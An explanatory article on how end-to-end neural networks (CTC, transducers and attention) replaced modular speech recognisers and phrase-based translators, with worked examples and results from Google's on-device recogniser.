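# How End-to-End Neural Models Replaced Modular Speech Recognition and Machine Translation Systems

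## How speech recognisers and translators were built from separate parts

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into text, and machine translation turns text in one language into text in another. Until the mid-2010s, engineers built both kinds of system from separate parts. A recogniser had one part for sounds, another for pronunciations and a third for word sequences. A translator had a table of phrases, a model of word order and a part for word sequences similar to the recogniser's. Single neural networks, trained on examples to do the whole task, then replaced these systems in both fields. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) describes a sudden break with many earlier lines of research, and *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) calls the single network the prominent approach to speech recognition.

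The reason end-to-end models replaced modular systems is disputed. One explanation is that they removed the connections between separate parts. Another is that they benefited from better learning methods, more data and faster computers, all of which might have helped modular systems too. A third view is that separate parts had advantages worth keeping.

A *modular system* consists of parts that engineers train separately and connect through fixed representations they choose. Each of these representations, such as a list of phoneme scores or a table of phrases, is an *interface*. An *end-to-end model* is one network that learns from input-output pairs with a single objective. *Joint training* means adjusting all the network's parameters together to reduce the error of the final output.

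### The speech recogniser

Write X for the audio and W for a sequence of words. The recogniser should return the words that are most probable given the audio:

Ŵ = argmax over W of P(W | X)

This probability is hard to model directly. By Bayes' rule it equals p(X | W) P(W) / p(X), and since p(X) is the same for every candidate W, dropping it does not change the winner:

Ŵ = argmax over W of p(X | W) P(W)

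This is the noisy-channel formula. It is named for the idea that the speaker's words pass through a channel that garbles them into sound, and the recogniser works backwards from the sound to the words. The *acoustic model* computes the first factor, which measures how well the sound fits the words. The *language model* computes the second, which measures how probable the words are before any sound is taken into account. The split changes nothing mathematically, but it matters a great deal in practice because the two factors can come from different data. The acoustic model needs recordings with transcripts, while the language model needs only text, which is far easier to get.

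*The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2007) uses the utterance "Stop that" to show how the parts of a speech recogniser work together.

The sound first goes through feature extraction. Every 10 milliseconds, a fixed program takes a window of about 25 milliseconds, measures the energy in some 20 frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them, and compresses the result. It then appends the rate at which each number is changing, and the rate of change of that rate. If "Stop that" lasts 0.8 seconds, this stage produces 80 vectors of about 40 numbers each. The stage has no training objective because people designed it, partly around the weaknesses of the next part, the acoustic model. That model usually assumes that the numbers are uncorrelated, so the compression makes them roughly so. Gales and Young describe the rates of change as a heuristic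 repair for another of the model's assumptions. The acoustic model receives only the 80 vectors, so no later part can recover what they leave out.

The *lexicon*, which works from the other end, is a list that spells each word in phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. English has about 40 of them. "Stop" is s-t-oh-p and "that" is th-ae-t. For these two words, the lexicon produces a string of seven phonemes with silence at either end. It too is largely made by hand and has no training objective.

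The acoustic model now has to score 80 vectors against seven phonemes, with nothing to mark where one phoneme ends and the next begins. The tool for this is the *hidden Markov model*. It represents a phoneme as a short chain of states, usually three. At each 10-millisecond step the process either stays in its state or moves on, with fixed probabilities, and the state it is in produces one feature vector from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of its own. Stronger systems use a mixture of several Gaussians per state, since differences of speaker, accent and gender give the data several peaks. The states are "hidden" because only the vectors are observable. Joining the seven phoneme models end to end gives a chain of 21 states, plus silence, and the acoustic score is the total probability of producing these 80 vectors along any route θ through the chain:

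p(X | W) = Σ over θ of Π over t of a(θₜ₋₁, θₜ) · b(xₜ | θₜ)

Here a is the probability of a move between states, and b is the probability that a state produces a given vector. The formula assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, and that each vector depends only on the state that produced it. Neither assumption holds for real speech, but with them the sum takes little computation.

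One model per phoneme is too crude, because neighbouring sounds change each other. The "oo" in "mood" is acoustically quite different from the "oo" in "cool", and the p in "stop that" loses its burst of air before the th. So engineers gave each phoneme a separate model for every pair of left and right neighbours, called a *triphone*. With 40 phonemes that makes 40³ = 64,000 possible triphones, most of which are rare or absent in any set of recordings. Engineers therefore *tied* similar states, so that they shared parameters. A decision tree for each state position of each phoneme splits the contexts with questions such as "is the right-hand neighbour a nasal?". People write the list of questions in advance, and the training procedure picks the one that most raises the likelihood of the training data. A large system has between 1,000 and 10,000 tied states. The tree can also supply a model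 for a triphone that never occurred in training.

Training the acoustic model requires recordings and their transcripts, but not hand-marked phoneme boundaries. The training procedure, expectation-maximisation, starts with every state identical. It computes the probability that each state produced each moment of each recording, then resets each state's average and spread to match those moments, weighted by the probabilities, and repeats. Each round raises the likelihood of the recorded sound given the transcript until it reaches a local maximum. The basic recipe maximises this likelihood rather than directly minimising the number of words the finished system gets wrong. More refined systems added discriminative training, which raises the correct transcript's score relative to those of competing transcripts. The acoustic model gives the search a score for each state at each moment.

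The usual language model was the *N-gram*, in which the probability of a word depends only on the one to three words before it. For a pair of words the estimate is a ratio of counts:

P(that | stop) ≈ count("stop that") / count("stop")

The language model is also trained to maximise likelihood, in this case the likelihood of text. Most possible word sequences never occur even in a large corpus, so raw counts would give them zero probability. Smoothing methods therefore take a little probability from the sequences that do occur and distribute it among the rest by falling back on shorter histories. The language model passes a single number per word to the rest of the system.

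The last part is the search, which involves no training. It considers word sequences in parallel and records only the best-scoring path to each state at each moment (the Viterbi algorithm). It also discards paths whose scores fall too far below the best. At the end of the utterance, it traces back through the recorded choices to recover the best-scoring word sequence. It can also keep several hundred alternatives, commonly in a compact network called a lattice, for a slower but better model to rescore.

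There is a telling detail in one of Gales and Young's footnotes. Working recognisers did not maximise p(X | W) P(W). They maximised

log p(X | W) + α log P(W) + β · (number of words)

with α typically between 8 and 20 and β between 0 and −20, both found by trial. Bayes' rule puts α at 1 and β at 0. The formula that justified the split into two parts would hold if each part gave true probabilities. Neither did, so engineers had to add a correction at the joint.

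### The hybrid system

Speech recognisers used neural networks well before end-to-end models replaced modular systems, but as a replacement for one part. In a *hybrid system*, a network supplies the state scores that the Gaussians used to supply (Bell, Fainberg and colleagues, 2020, *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition*). It takes in the feature vectors around one moment and outputs a probability for each state. Dividing that probability by the state's overall frequency gives a scaled likelihood, which replaces b in the formula for p(X | W).

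The parts around the network stayed the same. The hybrids of the 1990s mostly ignored neighbouring phonemes because computing power was limited, and they lost out to Gaussian systems that modelled them. The later, deeper networks that overtook the Gaussian systems used the same inventory of tied states. They often took their training labels from the older systems too. The networks are usually trained to identify the correct state at each moment, and engineers commonly determined the correct states by using an existing Gaussian system to align the recordings with their transcripts. Prabhavalkar and colleagues remark that deep learning at first left the classical architecture untouched. The hybrid is useful evidence because it has a modern learner inside the old interfaces.

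### The phrase-based translator

Translation researchers adopted the noisy-channel formula. Given a foreign sentence f, their systems looked for the English sentence e that maximises P(f | e) P(e), where P(f | e) is a translation model and P(e) is an ordinary language model of English. Researchers chose this separation deliberately. Och and Ney (2002), in *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, give the usual argument for preferring it to a direct model of P(e | f), which is that it "yields a modular approach" with two sources of knowledge that can be trained independently.

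The dominant version was *phrase-based translation*, which translates short sequences of words and joins the results. A "phrase" is any run of words, whether or not it forms a grammatical unit. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) compared ways of building phrase-based systems.

Building a statistical translator starts with a parallel corpus, a large set of sentences with their translations, and with *word alignment*, which identifies the words that correspond in each sentence pair. A program called Giza++ fits a word-by-word translation model by maximising the likelihood of the sentence pairs, and produces the alignments as a by-product. Its models can link each foreign word to at most one English word, which is often wrong. Koehn and colleagues therefore ran it in both directions, kept the links on which the two runs agreed, and used hand-made rules to add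 further links from either run. The next stage receives only a grid of yes-or-no links, without the alignment model's probabilities for them.

*Phrase extraction* then takes phrase pairs from the grid. A pair is legal if its words link only to each other. Take the German sentence "es gibt Hoffnung" and its translation "there is hope", with links es–there, gibt–is and Hoffnung–hope. "Es gibt" / "there is" is legal, but "es" / "there is" is not, because "is" links to "gibt", which lies outside the pair. Each pair is scored by relative frequency, the number of times the two phrases occur together divided by the number of times the English phrase occurs with any partner. No error measure guides this step. The interface is the phrase table, which can be very large. From 320,000 sentence pairs, Koehn and colleagues extracted over three million distinct pairs of up to four words. Many look useless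 ("house the" is one of their examples), so they tried keeping only grammatical units. That removed over 80% of the table and made the translations worse. A more principled method, which learned phrase correspondences directly, also performed slightly worse than the heuristic.

Languages order words differently, so a third part scores *reordering*. Zhai and Huang (2015), in *A Pilot Study Towards End-to-End MT Training*, give a handy Chinese example:

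Bùshí yǔ Shālóng jǔxíng le huìtán → Bush held a talk with Sharon

The translator covers word 1 ("Bush"), jumps to words 4–6 ("held a talk"), then goes back for words 2–3 ("with Sharon"). A simple reordering model multiplies the translation's score by α, a number below 1, for every source word jumped over. The first jump skips two words and the jump back crosses five, so the sentence gets a factor of α⁷. This model's only trainable parameter is α. Koehn and colleagues instead used a table of jump probabilities that a separate model had estimated from the parallel corpus. Both versions give the rest of the system one number per jump, and in the simple version that number does not depend on what the words mean.

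The language model is again an N-gram model, and it can be trained on text that has no translation. In *The TALP-UPC System for the WMT Similar Language Task*, Biesialska, Guardia and Costa-jussà (2019) report a typical mix of data for Spanish-to-Portuguese translation, with about 4.5 million sentence pairs and 10.9 million sentences in Portuguese alone.

To translate, the search builds the English sentence from left to right. It repeatedly picks some untranslated foreign words, appends a translation from the table, and keeps only the most promising partial sentences. Keeping 100 per stage was enough in Koehn and colleagues' tests.

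### Weighing the parts against each other

Och and Ney's paper is mainly about how to combine the scores. They point out that multiplying the language model by the translation model is optimal only if both are the true distributions, and everyone knew that they were poor approximations. So they replaced the product with a weighted sum, the *log-linear model*:

score(e, f) = λ₁h₁(e, f) + λ₂h₂(e, f) + … + λₘhₘ(e, f)

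Each h is a score from one part, usually a log-probability, and each λ is its weight. With two parts and both weights set to 1, this reduces to the noisy-channel formula. But h can be any score. Bertoldi, Haddow and Fouet (2009) note in *Improved Minimum Error Rate Training in Moses* that it can be a plain count of the output words, in which case its weight favours longer or shorter translations. Zhai and Huang list a typical set of scores: phrase probabilities in both directions, word-level translation probabilities in both directions, the language model, the reordering cost, and penalties for the number of phrases and the length of the output.

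Here are two candidate translations of "es gibt Hoffnung", with made-up log scores. Both have three words and keep the German order, so length and reordering don't affect which one scores higher.

| Candidate | Phrase table | Language model | Sum, weights 1 and 1 | Sum, weights 0.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it gives hope | −1.0 | −7.2 | **−8.2** | −11.3 |
| there is hope | −2.5 | −6.0 | −8.5 | **−10.25** |

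With equal weights the word-for-word rendering wins. With more weight on the language model the right one does, although neither part has changed.

Engineers set the weights using a *development set*, a small collection of translated sentences held back from the rest of training. Och and Ney tested this on German–English dialogue about appointments and travel, with 58,073 sentence pairs to train the parts and 276 German sentences to set the weights. With four parts, tuning the weights instead of leaving them equal raised BLEU (a translation score, defined below) from 43.9 to 49.7. Adding a word count raised it to 54.1. The tuned weights of the four parts, scaled to average 1, ran from 0.22 to 2.33. The test set had only 251 sentences from a narrow domain, so the size of the gain may not carry over, but the weights were clearly far from the equal ones the formula implied. Tuning raised the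 weight of the phrase score relative to the language model, the opposite direction from the speech recogniser's α.

Och and Ney chose the weights that made the reference translations most probable, and suggested minimising the error rate directly. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced the method that became standard for this. It works on a list of candidate translations for each development sentence. If one weight varies while the others stay fixed, each candidate's total score plots as a straight line, so the top-scoring candidate can change only where two lines cross, and the error is constant between crossings. The procedure can therefore find the exact error for every value of that weight and pick the value with the lowest, as *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Thayer and Uszkoreit, 2008)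 describes.

One stage of a phrase-based system optimised the quality of the final output by adjusting perhaps a dozen numbers. It could raise or lower the weight of the whole phrase table, but it could not correct a bad entry or the wrong word link that had produced it.

Neural networks were first added to existing translation systems, much as they had been in speech recognition. Stahlberg describes a period when they rescored candidate translations or supplied extra phrase scores while systems still used the log-linear sum, before a single network handled the whole task.

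### Word error rate and BLEU

Nearly all the evidence on why the single networks won comes as one of two numbers. *Word error rate* (WER) is the standard measure for speech. It is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that separates the output from a reference transcript, divided by the number of words in the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the speaker said "please stop that noise right now" and the recogniser wrote "oh please stop at noise now". There is one insertion ("oh"), one substitution ("at" for "that") and one deletion ("right"). The reference has six words, so the WER is 3/6, or 50%. Lower is better, and insertions can push the WER above 100%. Papers often report relative changes, so a fall from 10% to 8%, which is two percentage points, may be described as a 20% relative reduction. All errors count equally, so omitting "not" raises the WER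 as much as omitting "the".

Translation is harder to score because a sentence has many good translations. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, adapted the idea behind WER to this problem in 2002. BLEU counts how many of the output's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in one or more human reference translations. Each word earns credit only as often as it occurs in a single reference. Without that limit, an output consisting of "the" seven times would score 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat"; with it, the score is 2/7. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four proportions p₁ to p₄ and multiplies it by a penalty for outputs that are too short:

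BLEU = BP · (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the output length c is greater than the reference length r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Higher BLEU scores are better, and most papers multiply them by 100.

BLEU is calculated over a whole test set and means little for single sentences. "There is hope" is too short to contain a four-word sequence, and a fluent "East Asian economy" scores poorly if the references all read "economy of East Asia". Scores also depend on the number of references. One human translator in Papineni and colleagues' experiment scored 34.7 against four references and 25.7 against two, so a BLEU score is comparable only with others on the same test set.

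BLEU ranked translators well at first, putting three machine systems and two humans in the same order as human judges did. The gaps between its scores were less trustworthy. The two humans scored 19.3 and 25.7, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst machine, but the bilingual judges could not reliably tell the two humans apart.

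## How one network learns to recognise speech or translate

A speech recogniser receives a 0.8-second recording of "Stop that" as 80 feature vectors, while the transcript has nine characters, counting the space. The training data pairs the whole recording with the whole transcript but doesn't show which vectors correspond to which characters. Translation has a similar problem because source and target sentences usually differ in length, and their words can come in a different order.

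The standard way to train a neural network on a sequence needs a correct answer at every step. Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006) point out in *Connectionist Temporal Classification* that training recordings therefore had to be cut into labelled segments first. In hybrid systems, a hidden Markov model did this. Labelling segments is reasonable for phonemes, but it is less clear how to do it for letters. In "knife", an example from Prabhavalkar and colleagues, no stretch of sound obviously belongs to the k.

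Researchers found two main ways to train a network without specifying in advance how its input and output align. They can train it on the total probability of all possible alignments, or have it compute a soft alignment as it produces each word.

### Adding up every alignment

Graves and colleagues called their 2006 method *connectionist temporal classification* (CTC). The network has one output for each label, such as a phoneme or letter, and one more for a *blank*, which means "no new label here". At each frame (each time step of the input), these outputs are probabilities that sum to 1. Choosing one output per frame gives a *path*, whose probability is the product of the chosen outputs. A fixed rule turns the path into a transcript by merging identical neighbours and then deleting the blanks. With the blank written as "–", the paths "a–ab–" and "–aa––abb" collapse to "aab".

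The blank fills the time between labels and separates doubled letters. Every path for "see" needs a blank between the two e's, because "s–eee–" collapses to "se".

Many paths collapse to the same transcript y, and CTC adds them all up:

P(y | x) = Σ over paths π that collapse to y of Π over t of pₜ(πₜ)

Here x is the audio and pₜ(k) is the network's probability for label k at frame t. For example, a recording might have two frames and the correct transcript "a". The network might give "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.7 in the second, and assign the remaining probability in each frame to the blank.

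| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.42 |
| a– | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 |
| –a | 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.28 |
| **Total for "a"** | | **0.88** |

The missing 0.12 belongs to the path with two blanks, which collapses to an empty transcript.

With two frames, the sum has three terms. With 80 frames and the nine characters of "stop that", it has about 3 × 10¹⁸, too many to compute one by one. But many paths share their beginnings, so a running total can merge them. The method puts blanks around the target, as in "–a–", and after each frame records the total probability of the paths that have reached each position. After frame 1, the opening blank has 0.4 and "a" has 0.6. In frame 2, both groups can continue to "a", which gives (0.4 + 0.6) × 0.7 = 0.70. The paths already at "a" can also move to the closing blank, which gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. These sum to 0.88 again. For "stop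 that", the method needs 80 frames times 19 positions, or about 1,500 small calculations.

Training lowers −ln P(y | x) by gradient descent. At each frame, the update pushes the network's probability for a label towards the share of the total path probability that passes through that label. Paths with "a" in frame 1 account for 0.60 of the 0.88 total, or 68%. The network gave "a" only 60% there, so the update raises it. Expectation-maximisation divided credit among hidden Markov states in much the same way, but now the correction passes back through every layer of a network, and no older system has to align the recordings beforehand.

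Graves and colleagues tested CTC on TIMIT, a collection of English sentences with hand-marked phoneme boundaries. An ordinary network trained on those boundaries is penalised for misplacing a boundary slightly, even if it identifies the right phoneme. CTC does not penalise this, and its outputs typically form short spikes separated by blanks. CTC did better than both a hidden Markov model and a hybrid system with the same type of network.

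A quick way to get a transcript from the trained network is to take the most probable output at each frame and collapse the result, but the most probable path may not give the most probable transcript. Suppose that in each of two frames "a" has a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. The most probable path is two blanks, at 0.36, but the three paths that give "a" total 0.64. A slower search avoids this mistake by adding up the probabilities of all the paths that give each candidate beginning of the transcript.

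### Why the transducer conditions on earlier labels

The product in the CTC formula assumes that, given the audio, the label at one frame does not depend on the label at any other. Suppose a recording is equally consistent with "their" and "there". After "the", one frame splits its probability evenly between i and r, and the next splits it evenly between r and e. CTC multiplies the probabilities from the two frames, so "their" and "there" get 0.25 each, and the other half goes to two strings that aren't words, "theie" and "ther" (from the path "r, r").

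Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) assumes that, given the audio, the output at each frame is independent of the outputs at other frames, so it can mix letters from two possible spellings of a word. A powerful network can reduce these errors by using the surrounding sound to favour one spelling across frames, but Li (2021), in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, calls this assumption the most criticised feature of CTC. Engineers often used CTC only to train the acoustic model of a modular system, followed by a lexicon and a language model, so a recogniser that uses CTC is not necessarily end-to-end.

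Graves (2012), in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed the assumption with the *transducer*. It has an *encoder*, which reads the audio, and a *prediction network*, which reads the labels emitted so far. At frame t, after u labels, each network gives a score to every possible next label k, and the transducer adds the two scores and normalises:

P(k | t, u) = exp(fₜ(k) + gᵤ(k)) / Σ over k′ of exp(fₜ(k′) + gᵤ(k′))

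In the "their"/"there" example, the prediction network can give r a high score after "thei" and e a high score after "ther", so nearly all the probability goes to the two real words. Graves gives an example from a network that was learning to turn sound directly into letters. Partway through "SHOULD", the encoder gave high scores to O, U and L, which are all part of the vowel's spelling. The prediction network gave O a much higher score than the other two, so O had the highest combined score.

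The old recognisers also added an acoustic score to a language score, using a weight α that engineers set by trial and error. The transducer's two scores come from networks trained together against the same target, so there is no separate weight to tune.

The blank has a slightly different role here. It means "go to the next frame", and the transducer may emit any number of labels before it does so. With seven frames, one alignment for "see" is "–s–––ee–––": seven blanks and three letters, and the doubled e needs no special treatment. The possible alignments form the routes through a grid, where a blank moves one frame to the right and a label moves one step up. Training adds up all the routes with the same kind of running total as CTC:

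P(y | x) = Σ over alignments a of Π over i of P(aᵢ | tᵢ, uᵢ)

The product runs over T + U steps for T frames and U labels. One independence assumption remains, which is that the next label depends on which labels came before but not on the frames at which they came. Prabhavalkar and colleagues describe a later model, the recurrent neural aligner, that drops this assumption too, but this makes the exact sum intractable.

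At first, Graves's networks did worse on TIMIT than the best published system, which got 20.5% of phonemes wrong. His CTC network got 25.5% wrong and his transducer 23.2%. Graves suspected that the transducer's prediction network had too little training data. It was trained on about 150,000 phoneme labels, while ordinary language models were trained on millions of words. On its own, it predicted the next phoneme incorrectly 72.9% of the time.

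### Attention

Translation needed a different solution because it often changes word order, while CTC and the transducer both move through the input in order. Early neural translators used an *encoder-decoder*, in which an encoder network compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector and a decoder network produced the translation from it, word by word. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck. They kept a vector for every source word and added a mechanism, now called *attention*, that chooses among them for each target word.

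The same equations serve both fields. Let h₁, …, h_T be the encoder's vectors, one for each source word or each stretch of audio, and let sᵢ be the decoder's state just before output i, which summarises everything it has produced so far. A small learned function scores how relevant each hₜ is to that state. The scores become weights that sum to 1, and the weights give an average of the vectors:

αₜ,ᵢ = exp(score(hₜ, sᵢ)) / Σ over t′ of exp(score(hₜ′, sᵢ))

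vᵢ = Σ over t of αₜ,ᵢ hₜ

The decoder computes the probability of each possible next label from sᵢ and vᵢ. It then emits one, updates its state and repeats, until it emits a special label that marks the end of the sentence. The probability of the whole output is the product over these steps:

P(y | x) = Π over i of P(yᵢ | sᵢ, vᵢ)

If the decoder has translated "es gibt Hoffnung" as far as "there is", and the scores for the three German words are 0, 1 and 3, the weights are 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. The average vᵢ therefore consists mostly of the vector for "Hoffnung", and "hope" becomes the likely next word. The network needs no separate model for word order. In the sentence about Bush and Sharon, the weights can peak on the sixth Chinese word when the decoder outputs "talk" and on the third when it outputs "Sharon".

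Phrase-based systems could not later correct a wrong link between words. Attention weights are smooth functions of the network's parameters, so during training an error in an output word changes the alignment as well. Bahdanau and colleagues found that the learned alignments agreed well with intuition, and that their network translated English into French about as well as a leading phrase-based system.

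Attention makes no independence assumption, so each label can depend on the entire input and on every earlier label. This freedom has drawbacks for speech. Sound and text run in the same order, so a model that can attend to any part of the recording has to learn not to jump around. Prabhavalkar and colleagues cite work in which attention models did badly on long or noisy recordings for this reason, and in which training them jointly with CTC cut the error rate by 5 to 14% in relative terms. According to Li, such joint training became the usual approach. Basic attention also needs the whole recording before it can output the first letter, so it can't be used to display words as someone speaks.

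| | Treatment of alignment | What each label depends on | Can it write during speech? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | Sums over all paths | The audio | Yes, if the encoder reads only past sound |
| Transducer | Sums over all paths | The audio and all earlier labels | Yes, on the same condition |
| Attention | Computes soft weights | The whole audio and all earlier labels | Not in its basic form |

### Subword units in place of the lexicon

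All of these networks write by choosing from a fixed list of labels. Whole words work poorly as labels because most words are rare, and the network could never write a name missing from the list. Letters can spell anything, but they make the output long, and the network has to learn every spelling from scratch.

*Subword units*, also called word-pieces, are a compromise between whole words and single letters. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to make them, starts with a list of single letters. It repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a body of text and adds the result to the list, until the list reaches the desired size. Common words end up as single units. A rarer word such as "hopelessness" might become "hope", "less" and "ness", and an unfamiliar surname is split into short pieces or letters. A translation model can therefore produce words that never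 appeared whole in its training data, which a phrase table could not do.

In speech recognition, output units such as letters and word-pieces also replaced the pronunciation lexicon. The network maps sound directly to spelling and stores whatever it learns about pronunciation in its weights. Rao, Sak and Prabhavalkar (2018), in *Exploring Architectures, Data and Units For Streaming End-to-End Speech Recognition with RNN-Transducer*, found that word-pieces greatly reduced substitution errors compared with letters. Their best transducer used 30,000 word-pieces.

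A lexicon contains useful knowledge, and removing it can reduce accuracy. In *A Streaming On-Device End-to-End Model*, Sainath, He and colleagues (2020) compared Google's modular recogniser, which had a large lexicon, with a transducer that wrote word-pieces. On Indian English, the modular system had a WER of 23.9% and the transducer 24.7%. When they added recordings from eight other English-speaking countries to the transducer's training data, its WER fell to 17.8%. It also fell on Australian and British English, although on South African English the transducer remained slightly behind the modular system, at 14.8% against 14.3%. They didn't change the modular system, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of dropping the lexicon from that of the extra recordings, but it does show that recordings can supply knowledge that used to come from the lexicon.

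With these pieces in place, each part of the old systems has a rough counterpart in the new ones.

| Old part | What does its work in a single network |
|---|---|
| Feature extraction | Partly the encoder; a fixed program still measures the energy in frequency bands |
| Acoustic model with its tied triphone states | The encoder |
| Chain of hidden states that aligns sound and phonemes | The sum over alignments, or attention |
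| Lexicon | Subword units and the network's weights |
| Language model | The prediction network or the decoder |
| Word alignment and reordering model | Attention |
| Phrase table | The weights of the encoder and decoder |
| Weights for combining the scores | Nothing separate; joint training sets the scale of every score |
| Search through all the parts | A search through the outputs of one network |

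Systems called end-to-end thus still have some hand-chosen parts. The input still uses frequency bands, and the output uses a list of subword units that a separate procedure builds with its own objective. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that a strict definition of end-to-end would exclude such a list.

### From the first papers to products

The methods existed for years before they replaced older systems. CTC dates from 2006 and the transducer from 2012, but in those years the progress that users noticed came from hybrid systems. Schalkwyk (2019), in *An All-Neural On-Device Speech Recognizer*, recalls that research in 2012 showed large accuracy gains from deep learning, which Google soon adopted in Voice Search. Google then used CTC to improve its existing system, which helped halve the delay.

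Work on single networks for the whole task picked up around 2014, when Bahdanau and colleagues' paper introduced attention. Google put a single network into its translation service in 2016, but speech recognition took longer to change. In January 2018, Rao and colleagues reported that their transducer was only comparable to Google's best existing recogniser. The transducer's word error rate was 8.5% on spoken searches and 5.2% on dictation, compared with 8.3% and 5.4% for the existing recogniser.

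Li, of Microsoft, reported in 2021 that single networks held the best results on most benchmarks, but a large proportion of commercial recognisers were still hybrids. Besides being accurate, products have to respond quickly, adapt to new subjects and transcribe while the user is still talking, and engineers had spent decades making hybrids do this well. In 2023, Prabhavalkar and colleagues still described commercial use as lagging behind research.

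### Google's recogniser on the phone

Google's Pixel phones are the best-documented product to switch to an end-to-end recogniser, and reducing the recogniser's size was a motive from the start. The old one combined its acoustic model, lexicon and language model into a single search graph. Schalkwyk puts the graph at almost 2 GB, too big for a phone, so the phone had to send the audio to a server and wait for the result. It could not recognise speech without a connection. Engineers had tried shrinking each part, and the smaller versions worked for dictation and simple commands but were much less accurate for spoken searches.

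*Streaming End-to-end Speech Recognition For Mobile Devices* (He, Sainath and colleagues, 2018) describes a transducer whose encoder had eight layers of LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. The encoder used only past sound, so that words could appear while the person was still speaking. The prediction network had two LSTM layers. The whole model had 120 million parameters and chose from 4,096 word-pieces. It was trained on 35 million utterances, about 27,500 hours of speech.

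Much of the work went into speed. After the second layer, the encoder joined neighbouring frames in pairs, which halved the number of steps for the remaining layers and made the system 1.7 times as fast. The prediction network's output depends only on the text so far, so the search could store that output and reuse it whenever the same text recurred, saving 50 to 60% of that network's computation. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32 cut the model to 120 MB.

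Yanzhang He and colleagues compared the transducer with a modular recogniser of about the same size, 130 MB, which had a CTC acoustic model for phonemes, a lexicon of 500,000 words and two language models. The transducer's word error rate was 7.3% on spoken searches, against 9.2% for the modular system, and 4.2% on dictation, against 5.4%. It was also faster, needing at most 0.51 seconds of computing per second of speech for nine utterances in ten, against 0.86 for the modular system.

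Before compression, the modular system had a word error rate of 9.3% on searches, and a plain transducer that output letters had 8.1%. A technique for stabilising training, larger training batches and the switch from letters to word-pieces lowered the transducer's rate to 6.8%. About half of the total improvement therefore came from replacing the modular system, and about half from the later refinements.

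Some of the work done by the old components was hard to replace. Modular recognisers used hand-written rules to format numbers, turning "two twenty one b" into "221b". The transducer had to learn this from its training data, which contained too few examples. When a user said "call two double three four", it wrote "2 double 3 4" instead of "2334". To fix this, He and colleagues used a speech synthesiser to produce five million utterances containing numbers and added them to the training data. On a test set of synthesised speech containing numbers, the WER fell from 22.8% to 4.3%, below the modular system's 6.8%.

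Names from the user's contact list were also difficult, because no training set contains them all. The team used an old technique in which the phone built a small separate model of the user's names and songs, and the search added that model's score, with a tuned weight, to the transducer's. They also trained the transducer on 500 million more utterances, selected for their proper nouns and transcribed by Google's existing production recogniser. With both measures, the WER on real requests to call or text someone fell from 15.9% to 5.8%, compared with 6.8% for the modular system. The modular system remained slightly better on song titles, which included more unfamiliar words.

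In March 2019 Google released a recogniser of this kind for its Gboard keyboard on all Pixel phones, in American English only. According to Schalkwyk, the 450 MB model matched the accuracy of the server system, and compression reduced it to 80 MB. It worked offline and ran faster than real time on a single processor core.

The Pixel 4, later that year, added a second pass. A transducer still transcribed the words as the user spoke, and once the user had finished, an attention decoder rescored the transducer's best candidates using the whole recording. Sainath and colleagues compared a 0.18 GB phone model of this design with the full server recogniser, which took up about 87 GB: 0.1 GB for the acoustic model, 2.2 GB for a lexicon of 764,000 words, 4.9 GB for a first language model and 80 GB for a second.

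Sainath and colleagues also moved end-of-speech detection into the network. Voice assistants usually relied on a separate detector to tell when the user had stopped talking. If it fires too early, it cuts off the last words, and if it fires too late, the user has to wait. Sainath and colleagues trained the transducer to emit an end-of-query label, with penalties for being early or late. With the separate detector alone, the transducer's WER rose from 6.2% to 7.4%, with a median wait of 450 milliseconds. Adding the label brought the WER down to 6.8% and the wait to 430 milliseconds. This is some of the cleaner evidence for joint training, since the recogniser was otherwise much the same. However, the penalties were based on when speech ended in each recording, and a conventional recogniser supplied those times.

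The transducer on the phone closed the microphone sooner than the conventional server system but displayed the words later. In *A Better and Faster End-to-End Model for Streaming ASR*, Li, Gulati and colleagues (2020) measured when the correct full text first appeared. The median was 150 milliseconds before the user finished speaking for the conventional system and 170 milliseconds after for the transducer. The full text can appear before the user finishes because the end of a query is often predictable.

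The transducer learned to delay its output because training sums over alignments, which rewards the right labels at any frame, and later frames offer more evidence. The conventional system learned from recordings with fixed alignments, so it could not delay its labels in this way. Forcing the transducer to follow another model's alignment made the words appear 210 milliseconds sooner, but raised the WER from 6.0% to 6.9%. A method called FastEmit needs no alignment and instead strengthens the gradient for emitting a label relative to the gradient for emitting a blank. It made the words appear 180 milliseconds sooner and raised the WER only to 6.2%.

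Li and colleagues then made up the lost accuracy with a stronger second pass and a better encoder, the Conformer, which combines attention across audio frames with filters over neighbouring frames. The new system had a WER of 5.4%, and the microphone closed after a median wait of 290 milliseconds. Its text appeared 80 milliseconds before the end of speech, and the old system still did better on that measure alone. FastEmit and the built-in end-of-query label went into the Pixel 5 in 2020.

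The model for the Pixel 6 followed in 2021. Sainath, He and colleagues describe it in *An Efficient Streaming Non-Recurrent On-Device End-to-End Model*. They added a small, separately trained language model for rare words. They also replaced the LSTM prediction network with little more than a lookup table for the last five word-pieces, which cut the network's parameters from 23.4 million to about 2 million and left the WER on searches unchanged at 5.6%. The prediction network takes the place of the language model in older systems, but it evidently did not need a long memory of the text for ordinary searches.

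| Voice search | WER | Median wait for microphone to close | Wait at 90th percentile | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
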